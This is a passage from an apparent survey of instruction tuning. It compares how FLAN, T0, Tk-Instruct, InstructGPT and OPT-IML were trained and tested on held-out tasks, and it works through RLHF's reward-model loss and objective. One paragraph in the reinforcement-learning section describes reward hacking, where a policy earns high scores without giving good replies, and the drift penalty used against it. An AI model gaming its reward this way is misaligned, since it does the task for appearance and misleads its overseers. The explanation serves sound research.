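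Webson and colleagues collected prompts through an open call to researchers, and 36 people in eight countries contributed. They asked for variety and required only that a fluent English speaker new to the task could understand each prompt. In testing, T0 chose the answer option it gave the highest probability. Webson and colleagues reported the median score over all the prompts for a dataset, without picking the best one, so their headline result is stricter than FLAN's.

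T0 beat untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine. GPT-3 may have had an advantage, because its published scores probably came from carefully chosen prompts. When Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts, the published prompt gave 58.8%, while the other nine gave scores close to guessing. They also tested T0 and two versions with more training data on 14 tasks from BIG-bench. On 13 of them, at least one of the three models outperformed all the untuned comparison models.

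T0 scored lower than GPT-3 only on Winogrande and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are redundant for such tasks, so Webson and colleagues removed them from the test prompts. T0's score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's, but its score on Winogrande didn't change substantially. An instruction can therefore make a tuned model worse at a task it can do without one, but this doesn't explain T0's weak result on Winogrande.

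Using more prompts per dataset helped T0 but not FLAN. Training T0 with one prompt per dataset improved substantially on untuned T5. Increasing the average to 5.7 prompts raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer, raised the median on 9. The difference in scores between good and bad prompts also narrowed on most datasets.

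Webson and colleagues then increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55. The median rose at both steps on all five inference datasets, which were still held out, but sensitivity to wording did not consistently fall. By the second step, the training data included sentence completion, which they had originally left out because it might be too close to inference. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training on a related task, which is a weaker result than transfer to an unfamiliar one.

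### The disagreement about small models

Wei and colleagues also tuned models of five sizes. Tuning improved performance on held-out clusters at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made it worse at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. T0 seems to contradict this, since both the 11-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter version improved.

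Webson and colleagues offered two explanations. One was T5's architecture and pretraining, since models that learn by restoring deleted text often do better after further training. The other was their prompts, which varied more in length and style than FLAN's. One prompt has the user pose as an administrator of a question website asking whether to merge two posts.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, tested the first explanation by pretraining several kinds of model with about the same amount of computation, then tuning them on T0's mixture. A decoder-only model with 4.8 billion parameters, pretrained like LaMDA-PT to predict the next token, rose from 42.4% to 51.4% on T0's held-out datasets. An encoder-decoder model reached 60.6% when pretrained to restore deleted text, but only 45.8%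 when pretrained to continue text. T0 therefore benefited from the combination of its architecture and pretraining. But the small decoder-only model also improved, so FLAN's architecture can't by itself explain why its small models got worse.

However, guessing on those datasets gives 41.7%, so the untuned decoder-only model's score had almost no room to fall. FLAN's untuned models received GPT-3's prompts, which probably brought out more of their ability and left more room for a decline. Wang, Roberts and colleagues also tested the same model on about 30 datasets with GPT-3-style prompts, and tuning raised its score from 44.2% to 50.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing. This broader test only partly solves the problem, because it included three of T0's training datasets and others of types covered in training.

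Later work also counts against a general size threshold. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) found that tuning improved held-out performance even in a decoder-only model with 560 million parameters, though the untuned models were again close to guessing. *The Flan Collection* (2023) trained T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, only the smallest model's score peaked before the full number of tasks. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller models should not have kept improving with over a thousand. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) found that a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved steadily as its instruction data grew from 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but it measured the quality of responses to general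 requests and did not hold out task types.

The harm that Wei and colleagues found is probably specific to their models and training mixture. Differences in the datasets and prompts are the most likely cause, because a decoder-only model of similar size gained from T0's mixture. None of these experiments changed only the prompts, so Webson and colleagues' second explanation is plausible but untested.

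### Super-NaturalInstructions: many narrow tasks

FLAN and T0 each drew on a few dozen datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded Natural Instructions from 61 tasks to 1,616, covering 76 task types and 55 languages. The 88 contributors adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, and invented simple tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition (57 words on average), and most have examples of right and wrong answers.

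Wang, Mishra and colleagues set aside 12 task types for testing. These contained 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also excluded any training task that used the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiment. Otherwise, a model trained to summarize a set of articles could be tested on writing headlines for articles it had already seen, much as the agent in the four-room grid had already seen the cells of its held-out room.

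Super-NaturalInstructions trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, Tk-Instruct, on these tasks. In both training and testing, the model's prompts contained the task definition and two solved examples, so its results are not zero-shot. It also had to write out its answers, whereas T0 only had to choose among options.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. The shared words don't have to be next to each other. If the longest shared sequence has L words, and the answer and reference have m and n words, the usual balanced form of the score is

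ROUGE-L = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference summary is "Council closes bridge" and a model writes "The council will close the bridge Monday". The longest shared sequence is "council … bridge", which has two words (L = 2). The model's summary has seven words (m = 7) and the reference has three (n = 3), so the score is 40. "Council opens bridge" also shares two words with the reference but is only three words long, so it scores 67 even though it is false. For a task with a one-word answer, the score is 100 if the word is right and 0 otherwise, so the average score equals accuracy.

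The table gives average scores on the 119 English test tasks. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences.

| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the answer from one of the examples | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, untuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
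| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct scored more than twice as high as the untuned T5 model it started from. Wang, Mishra and colleagues estimated the upper limit using a T5 model trained on labelled examples of the test tasks, and Tk-Instruct closed about 70% of the gap between the two T5 models.

Tk-Instruct's lead of 9.9 points over InstructGPT is harder to interpret. Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this format, while OpenAI had trained InstructGPT for a different purpose on data it did not release. ROUGE-L may also penalize a correct answer written as a full sentence when the reference is shorter. This does not seem to have distorted the overall ranking much, since crowdworkers' ratings of several methods followed ROUGE-L very closely. The crowdworkers judged 77% of Tk-Instruct's answers to be at least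 as good as the reference. ROUGE-L is less reliable on individual tasks such as correcting grammar, where copying the input unchanged can score well.

T0 had the oddest result in the table. It scored only 2.1 points above untuned T5 and 3.8 above copying an example's answer, although it had beaten untuned T5 on every dataset in its own tests. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that their instructions were too different in style from T0's training prompts. T0 was trained on conversational prompts without solved examples, but their instructions were long definitions followed by two examples. T0 also had to generate its answers, whereas in its own tests it had only ranked the options it was given.

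Sutawika and colleagues found the same effect in the other direction. A multilingual version of Tk-Instruct did significantly worse on conversational prompts like T0's than a model of the same size trained on such prompts. They attributed this to the labelled fields in Tk-Instruct's training data, such as "Definition", "Input" and "Output". Neither comparison isolates the effect of prompt style, because the models also differed in their training tasks. But each model did better in the format it was trained on, so it is unlikely that T0 simply had a worse training mixture.

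In terms of goal conditioning, T0 had learned to handle new goals described in one format and lost most of this ability when the format changed. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found smaller versions of this problem in their own collection, where models trained only on definitions did poorly when the prompt contained only examples.

Super-NaturalInstructions was large enough to test how the number of training tasks affects performance. With a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, the score grew roughly as a + b log(number of tasks), so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Longpre and colleagues later found the same pattern on MMLU. Adding more examples of each task helped much less, because performance levelled off at 64 per task. Across 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples from a collection of five million.

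More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. The next smaller size of T5, trained on all 757 tasks, scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks. The tasks were chosen at random, so a larger sample usually contained both more task types and more tasks of each type. The curve doesn't separate these two effects, whereas FLAN's experiments showed gains both from new clusters and from more datasets within a cluster.

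### What counted as unseen

The three experiments held out different things and tested the models in different ways.

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of each model's training | One task type and some close relatives | Four task types | 12 task types and all tasks from the same source datasets |
| Test prompt | Instruction | Instruction | Definition and two solved examples |
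| Form of answer | Choices and free text | Choices | Free text |

FLAN's results support the claim that training a large model on many task types makes it better at one left out of training, including some types that involve writing. They don't show that a single copy could handle several unfamiliar types. FLAN also left some related clusters in the training data. For example, a copy tested on factual questions without a passage had still trained on questions about passages, so it had already practiced answering questions.

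T0 provides better evidence that one model can generalize to several task types left out of training at once. Its result on natural language inference is the most persuasive, because training excluded both inference and sentence completion, which was suspected to be related. But all 11 main test datasets involved choosing among given answers, so they don't test whether T0 could write an unfamiliar kind of text, such as a headline or a poem, when asked.

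Tk-Instruct was tested on more task types than FLAN or T0, and it had to produce the answers itself. Its main score supports the claim that it can learn a new task from a description and examples together. The score doesn't establish that the model worked out the task from the instruction alone, because the two examples also showed what to do.

All three results also depend on how the researchers sorted the datasets. Wei and colleagues treated commonsense reasoning as a separate task type. Webson and colleagues considered the category too varied and sorted mainly by format, so a commonsense dataset could count as multiple-choice question answering and appear in training. The same test can therefore be unseen under one scheme but not another, because natural language tasks have no fixed boundaries like the walls between rooms in the grid.

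The researchers also count tasks differently. A task in FLAN is usually a whole dataset, while Super-NaturalInstructions can divide one dataset into several. Longpre and colleagues compared the collections by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each and testing it on MMLU without examples. The model scored 41.4% with FLAN's mixture, 46.1% with an expanded version of T0's, and 35.6% with Super-NaturalInstructions, which has by far the most tasks. The log-linear curve therefore holds within a collection but doesn't predict which of two collections will work better. Super-NaturalInstructions' low score may also reflect another mismatch in prompt style.

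Longpre and colleagues later combined all three collections with further data. The mixture includes natural language inference and most of the other task types that the original experiments held out, so a model trained on it can no longer be tested for transfer to an unseen type with those datasets. The researchers instead used MMLU as a held-out test, because none of its questions were in the training data. MMLU would not count as held out under FLAN's rule, since the mixture contained many other question-answering datasets.

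## What did InstructGPT add with real requests and human preferences?

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct learned from datasets that researchers had built to study language tasks, and every record included an answer to imitate. Much of the training for OpenAI's InstructGPT instead used requests from OpenAI's customers, and its last stage rewarded replies that people were likely to prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate written answers, then trained a second network to predict which replies people preferred, and finally trained the model on new requests, using the second network's predictions as the reward.

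### Where the requests came from

Most customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each customer. They also hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write answers and compare replies.

Customers rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3, so the labelers wrote the first ones themselves, basing some on the uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on this material, released it, and collected the requests that people sent to it.

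| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the first step, so only a small share came from real requests. Many of the labelers' prompts repeated the same instruction with a different selection of solved examples.

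Some prompts didn't state the task. A customer who wanted a story about a wise frog could write "Write a story about a wise frog", but could also paste in two frog stories and leave room for a third, or type only the opening line of one. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the customer wanted and to skip prompts where this was very unclear. The goal was therefore the labeler's interpretation of the prompt, which is less precisely defined than the task in a FLAN template or a target position on a table.

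### From written answers to a reward model

The first step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' answers. This step showed that imitating written answers can diverge from producing what people want. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting unseen written answers, which is normally a sign to stop training. But human ratings kept improving with further passes, so Ouyang and colleagues made 16. They gave the models intended for reinforcement learning only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

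For the second step, they replaced the last layer of a language model, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. This reward model reads a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score, r_θ(x, y). Labelers ranked K replies to each prompt, which gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or between 6 and 36. The loss is

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

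where y_w is the reply that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is an average over the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor in front stops prompts with many ranked replies from dominating the training.

For the request to summarize the article about the bridge in three words, the reward model might give "Council closes bridge" a score of 1.2 and "The council will close the bridge Monday" a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the short version with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. This pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeler does prefer the short version, and 1.31 if the labeler prefers the long one. In the second case, training raises the long version's score relative to the short version's.

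Only differences between replies to the same prompt affect the loss. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to the bridge request would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores rank replies to one request but can't show whether the model did better on that request than on another. A reward model can also give a higher score to the better of two summaries when both are bad. The robot's test in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, by contrast, returned success or failure for each attempt separately.

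### One scorer for all instructions

A single reward model scored replies to every kind of request. If the instruction changes from "in three words" to "in one full sentence", the scores of the two bridge summaries should swap order, even though the summaries are the same. The reward model therefore plays the same role as the success test that a designer writes for goal-conditioned robots, which takes the goal as an input. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists reuse across tasks as an advantage of reward models over methods that draw rewards directly from data or tools.

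For this to work on unfamiliar requests, the reward model has to generalize too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one comparison changes the score of an unseen prompt and reply. If training leaves the model's internal representations fixed, the change depends largely on how those representations relate the unseen example to the training comparison. Like the policy, the reward model gets much of its ability to generalize from pretraining, because pretrained representations capture meaning and so let it learn something about replies that share no tokens with its training data.

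Recent reward models still respond only weakly to some parts of a prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four replies in clearly different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then wrote four new prompts for each request, each of which made a different reply the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, the best reply was terse and formal if the prompt asked for a precise legal definition, but long and casual if it asked for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers. A scorer that ignored the prompt would always rank the replies in the same order, so it would pick the best reply 25% of the time and rank half of all pairs correctly. The best results among 24 reward models were 49% for picking the best reply and 70% for ranking pairs.

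The same models were also sensitive to wording, and even the one with the best score on pairs gave the same ranking for three phrasings of a request only 58% of the time. Zhou and Li varied style rather than whether a reply did the task, and language models wrote all the prompts and replies. A reward model could therefore do poorly here and still recognize a failed summary. But the results are a reason to doubt that a scorer uses the whole instruction just because it receives it as input.

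### What reinforcement learning optimizes

In the third step, the environment presents a random customer prompt, the model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after slot machines, which pay out once per pull. The whole reply counts as one action. The model still produces it token by token, and to help with this, the PPO algorithm trains a second network to estimate the eventual reward from the prompt and the reply so far. This network starts as a copy of the reward model. It closely resembles the function V(s,g) of Schaul and colleagues, with the prompt as the goal and the unfinished reply as the state.

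The full training objective, which the model's parameters φ are adjusted to maximize, is

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

The first average covers customer prompts x and the replies y that the current policy, π_RL, writes to them. The second covers passages z from GPT-3's pretraining text. The three terms work as follows:

- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score.
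- The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, π_SFT. It grows as a reply becomes more probable than it was before reinforcement learning.
- The term with γ is the pretraining objective, which keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty light. The supervised model in the earlier example gave "Council closes bridge" a probability of 0.005. Raising that to 0.5 would add a penalty of 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09, much less than the one-point gap between the two summaries. In a 100-token reply, each token would have to become about 65% more probable on average before the penalty reached one point.

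The penalty is necessary because the reward model learned from a limited range of replies, so training a policy to score highly can produce replies that earn high scores without being good, a problem called reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that such replies lay far from the supervised model's replies in a reward model's internal representation, while normal replies after reinforcement learning did not. That supports a penalty for drift, although InstructGPT's penalty measures changes in probability rather than distance in that representation. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, human ratings were poor both without a penalty and with one 100 times as strong as InstructGPT's.

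The InstructGPT team added the pretraining term after finding that reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tests. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that require reasoning over a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
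| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The term recovered most of the loss in translation and on SQuADv2 but very little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had already reduced the score to 15.8. A stronger drift penalty did not replace the term, since in the smallest model even the strongest penalty failed to restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores and sharply lowered the reward.

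Ouyang and colleagues don't describe their work as goal conditioning, but they cite related research on agents that follow instructions in simulated environments, including a 2018 paper by Bahdanau and others titled *Learning to understand goal specifications by modelling reward*. Wang, Mishra and colleagues come closer in Super-NaturalInstructions, where they call instructions "a versatile way of defining goals".

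### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in training. For most comparisons, labelers judged each model's replies against those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. On this measure, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. When labelers compared the 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3 directly, they preferred InstructGPT's reply 85% of the time, give or take 3 points.

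GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had no instruction tuning. When asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, it added the next step of the recipe. InstructGPT began with the same baking step, but then produced a list, with made-up quantities. Two of the researchers competed to find introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 still lost 71% of the time with the winning text in front of each prompt. The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

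Labelers also checked for specific faults. On tasks where the reply should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often. It remained unreliable when a request combined several constraints or set an exact number of sentences for a summary, so it might well have failed to keep the headline to three words.

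The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons. This is the best evidence that the second and third steps improved on imitation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from human preferences, because those steps also used tens of thousands of customer requests, while the supervised model had seen only 1,430. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on written answers to the same customer requests, and OpenAI did not report one.

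### New customers, new labelers and rare languages

Splitting the data by customer prevented InstructGPT from being tested on near-copies of its training prompts, but it didn't hold out any type of task. For example, two companies may both want advertisements, but for different products. In the four-room grid, a new customer's request is more like a missing cell in a familiar room than a missing room. FLAN and T0 provide stronger evidence about unfamiliar types of task, while InstructGPT's test is closer to what users ask for.

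The preferences carried over to other labelers, within limits. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Neither figure could have been much higher, since two training labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. However, all the labelers came through the same two hiring companies, and their agreement doesn't show whose preferences the labels express.

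The evidence that InstructGPT's instruction-following generalizes further, to other languages and to code, is qualitative. Over 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with a list of other story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When asked what a list did in a short program, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a fluent explanation that wasn't quite right. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

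The paper also reports a less successful case, in which InstructGPT answered a Swedish request for the frog story mostly in English, keeping the Swedish word "groda" for the frog. The French prompt had ended with "en français", but the Swedish one didn't name a language, so the model may have followed an explicit instruction in the first case and defaulted to English in the second. Two examples can't settle this, but they suggest that a model can learn to carry out requests written in a language that is rare in its training data without learning to reply in that language.

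### Customer requests and academic tasks

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether public datasets would have worked just as well. They trained two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on data from T0++, the largest version of T0's mixture, using about a million examples for each. For each copy, they kept the version from the stage of training that scored highest on their reward model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time, both give or take 4 points.

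Those figures combine the effect of different data with the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model is a fairer comparison, because it and the two copies all learned by imitation from the same starting point. The FLAN copy won 29.8% of comparisons against it and the T0 copy won 26.8%, although the supervised model had learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. The choice of tasks and answers evidently mattered a great deal even without a reward model. The labelers' style may have mattered too, since the people who judged the replies had also written the answers the supervised model learned from.

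Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations for the result. First, classification and question answering are common in public datasets because they are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets rarely contain as wide a variety of inputs as real users provide. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either one separately. That would require, for instance, adding open-ended tasks to FLAN's data and repeating the comparison.

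Tk-Instruct, a much smaller model trained on public datasets, beat InstructGPT by about ten points on academic tasks, but that comparison used a different version of InstructGPT from the one in the results above. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested text-davinci-001, a model OpenAI offered to customers, on 20 examples from each task. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on human answers and on its models' own best-rated replies, without the third step, PPO. Tk-Instruct's lead is therefore not evidence against reinforcement learning.

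The tests differed as much as the models did. Super-NaturalInstructions contains mostly tasks with short answers, scored with ROUGE-L. OpenAI's labelers compared whole replies to requests for stories, ideas and advice, where a one-line answer in the style of an academic dataset would usually lose. Each team's model won on requests similar to its training data, under a measure that suited those requests.

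Together, the two results are evidence against ranking these models on a single scale of how well they follow instructions. A policy trained on many goals does best on goals like those it was trained on, and each team trained its models on a particular selection. InstructGPT also did worse on DROP and translation than the GPT-3 model it started from. This supports the same conclusion and leaves fewer alternative explanations, because those two models differ in fewer ways. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

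## Where does success on held-out tasks come from?

There are three main explanations for an instruction-tuned model's success at a task type that its designers left out of tuning. The task may resemble the training tasks more than its label suggests. Practice on many different instructions may have taught the model a general skill of following them. Or the model may have acquired the ability in pretraining, and tuning only made it easier to use. The first explanation is a reason to add tasks close to the ones users want, the second to add as many kinds of instruction as possible, and the third to put the effort into pretraining.

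### Resemblance to the training tasks

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tested models at several distances from their training data. They merged eight collections, including those behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. With most of these they tuned OPT, a family of open Meta models that perform about as well as GPT-3. They then tested the models on three kinds of material:

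- tasks from categories that were absent from training
- new tasks from categories that training covered
- new examples of the training tasks themselves

To prevent test tasks from leaking into training, the researchers searched for runs of 13 tokens that appeared in both training and test examples, and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs of tasks by hand. They also removed templates that reversed a task, because a question-answering dataset could otherwise have given the model practice in writing questions, which belongs to a different category.

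The table shows zero-shot scores for a 30-billion-parameter OPT model tuned on different numbers of tasks. Most of the scores are ROUGE-L, out of 100.

| Training tasks | Cause and effect (category absent from training) | Question answering (new tasks) | Question answering (new examples of training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 86.8 |
| 64 | 21.2 | 20.3 | 87.7 |
| 256 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 87.2 |
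| 1,024 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 87.2 |
| 1,531 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 86.4 |

The columns contain different test tasks, so only the changes within a column are comparable. More training tasks did not help with tasks the model had already practised. They helped greatly with new question-answering tasks, which fits the resemblance explanation, because a larger random sample is more likely to include a task that closely resembles each test task. But scores on cause-and-effect tasks rose almost as much, although no training task came from that category.

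After tuning on 16 tasks, the model could already do much of the cause-and-effect work if the prompt included five solved examples. It scored 50.3, compared with 59.6 for the model tuned on all 1,531 tasks, so the additional tasks mostly saved the user from having to supply examples. On question answering, however, five examples brought the 16-task model only to 24.4, so tuning on more tasks must have done more than replace the examples.

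Even the form of a reply can depend on how closely the training tasks resemble the held-out ones. Iyer and colleagues had 14 datasets in which the answers give the reasoning before the conclusion and the prompts explicitly ask for this. They kept two for testing. A model tuned without the other twelve had a ROUGE-L score of 2.4 on these two, and making the twelve 1% of the training mixture raised the score to 31.3. Larger shares brought no further gain. The model probably learned to write its steps down, which would raise ROUGE-L because the metric compares the reply with a reference that includes them. It is unlikely to have learned to reason from so little data. Still, the model apparently did not follow explicit requests for step-by-step reasoning until it was trained on similar ones.

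### The fuzzy boundaries between tasks

Even when a task category is held out of training, the training data may contain closely related tasks under other names. In discussing this problem for T0, Webson and colleagues point out that most people would call a history exam and a physics exam different tasks, and would care less about whether the exams were multiple choice. This supports sorting datasets by content, though content has no clear boundaries either. For example, other researchers had classified a set of grade-school science questions as common sense, but the T0 team found most of them hard to answer.

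"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization", the paper that introduced T0, sorts datasets mostly by format, which hides other overlaps between them. In the question-answering dataset ReCoRD, answering every question means working out what a phrase refers to. This is coreference resolution, one of T0's held-out task types. The paper excludes ReCoRD for a different reason, but considers it impractical to search every question-answering dataset for such cases.

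The FLAN team also withheld paraphrase datasets from training when testing natural language inference, whereas the T0 team kept them in. The T0 team argued that the tasks differ, because inference is about whether one sentence follows from another, while paraphrases must follow from each other. One team member read through two inference datasets and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. The team also cited earlier work in which a model did worse at inference after first being trained on a paraphrase dataset. If they are right, training a model on one task may not help it with another, even when the two look alike to people.

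He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, therefore measured the similarity between individual examples, ignoring task labels. They used a small language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, with similar lists for examples related in wording and content. Then they tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open Meta model, on data from 1,600 tasks and tracked its loss on 225 held-out tasks. The loss is lower when the model gives the reference answers a higher probability. It fell fastest and furthest when training began with the examples most similar to the held-out tasks, and least when training began with the most dissimilar ones. Sorting individual examples by similarity also worked better than sorting whole tasks.

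A further experiment separated the effect of similar data from that of its order. For each test example, the researchers picked out the most similar training example, set those aside, and repeated this until they had ranked over a million examples. One model trained only on examples from the dissimilar end of the ranking. A second model trained on dissimilar examples for the first half of its training and similar ones for the second half. Their loss curves matched until about step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further.

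This is good evidence that similar data help, but it doesn't show what the model learns from them. A model's loss improves when it learns the expected length and format of an answer, and similar examples are the ones that show both. He and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model and few runs, and that their similarity measures have little theoretical basis.

Another of their results is hard to explain by similarity between the training and test tasks. On the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the model's scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within ten training steps, or 160 examples. Those examples came from at most 160 of the 746 training tasks, so they probably included nothing close to most of the test tasks.

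### Variety in the instructions

A model trained on only a few instructions can memorize a separate procedure for each. When there are enough instructions, learning to interpret them may be easier. This idea is hard to test on ordinary datasets because each added task also makes the training mixture more likely to resemble the test tasks, and because the model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided both problems by training small models from scratch on an artificial task.

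The instruction in this task is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", since only the leftmost match changes. The rule is the goal g and the string is the input x, so researchers can vary them separately. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at a million examples and changed how many different rules it contained. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with unseen rules.

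Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. Generalization appeared abruptly at around 400 rules. In another version of the experiment, some rules did not match their input, and the correct response was to return the string unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged, so they were right only when no change was needed.

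The kinds of rules mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the rules to strings with a regular structure: repeated letters such as "aaabbbccc", repeated patterns such as "abcabc", or mirrored patterns such as "abccba". Models trained on only one of these kinds had zero accuracy on less regular rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help. Models trained on all three kinds, with more than 500 rules, could apply rules without any such structure.

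Varied inputs mattered too. With 1,000 rules, accuracy was 41% when the string to be replaced appeared exactly once in each training input and 94% when the number of appearances varied. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), which includes the same test, concludes that models need at least 500 different rules and diverse inputs.

These numerical thresholds don't carry over to natural language. The rewriting rules all perform the same operation on different letters, while natural instructions differ in many ways at once, and a pretrained model starts with prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out both language and prior knowledge. Pretrained models still seem to need varied instructions, at least for unusual tasks. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters by an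 amount given in the instruction. When the training data contained few different instructions, the model handled only the cases that required no change.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, continued this work with algebra and ordinary instruction data. They tuned Mistral-7B to apply identities such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more identities made the model more accurate on unseen ones.

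A Mistral-7B model tuned on 20,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic scored 25.3 on IFEval, which tests how well models follow checkable instructions. Quadrupling the number of problems left the score almost unchanged at 24.7, but replacing half of the original 20,000 with general requests raised it to 43.9. The added variety may explain this gain, but resemblance to the test explains it just as well, because IFEval's prompts are more like general requests than mathematics problems.

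Zhang and colleagues' programming experiment is harder to explain by resemblance between training and test tasks. A code model tuned on 20,000 programming examples averaged 64.2% on four programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general requests raised the average to 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% from 75,000 programming examples. The general requests were surely less like the tests than the examples they replaced. But the gain was only about three points, and it nearly vanished when they replaced 5,000 examples.

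### What pretraining already supplied

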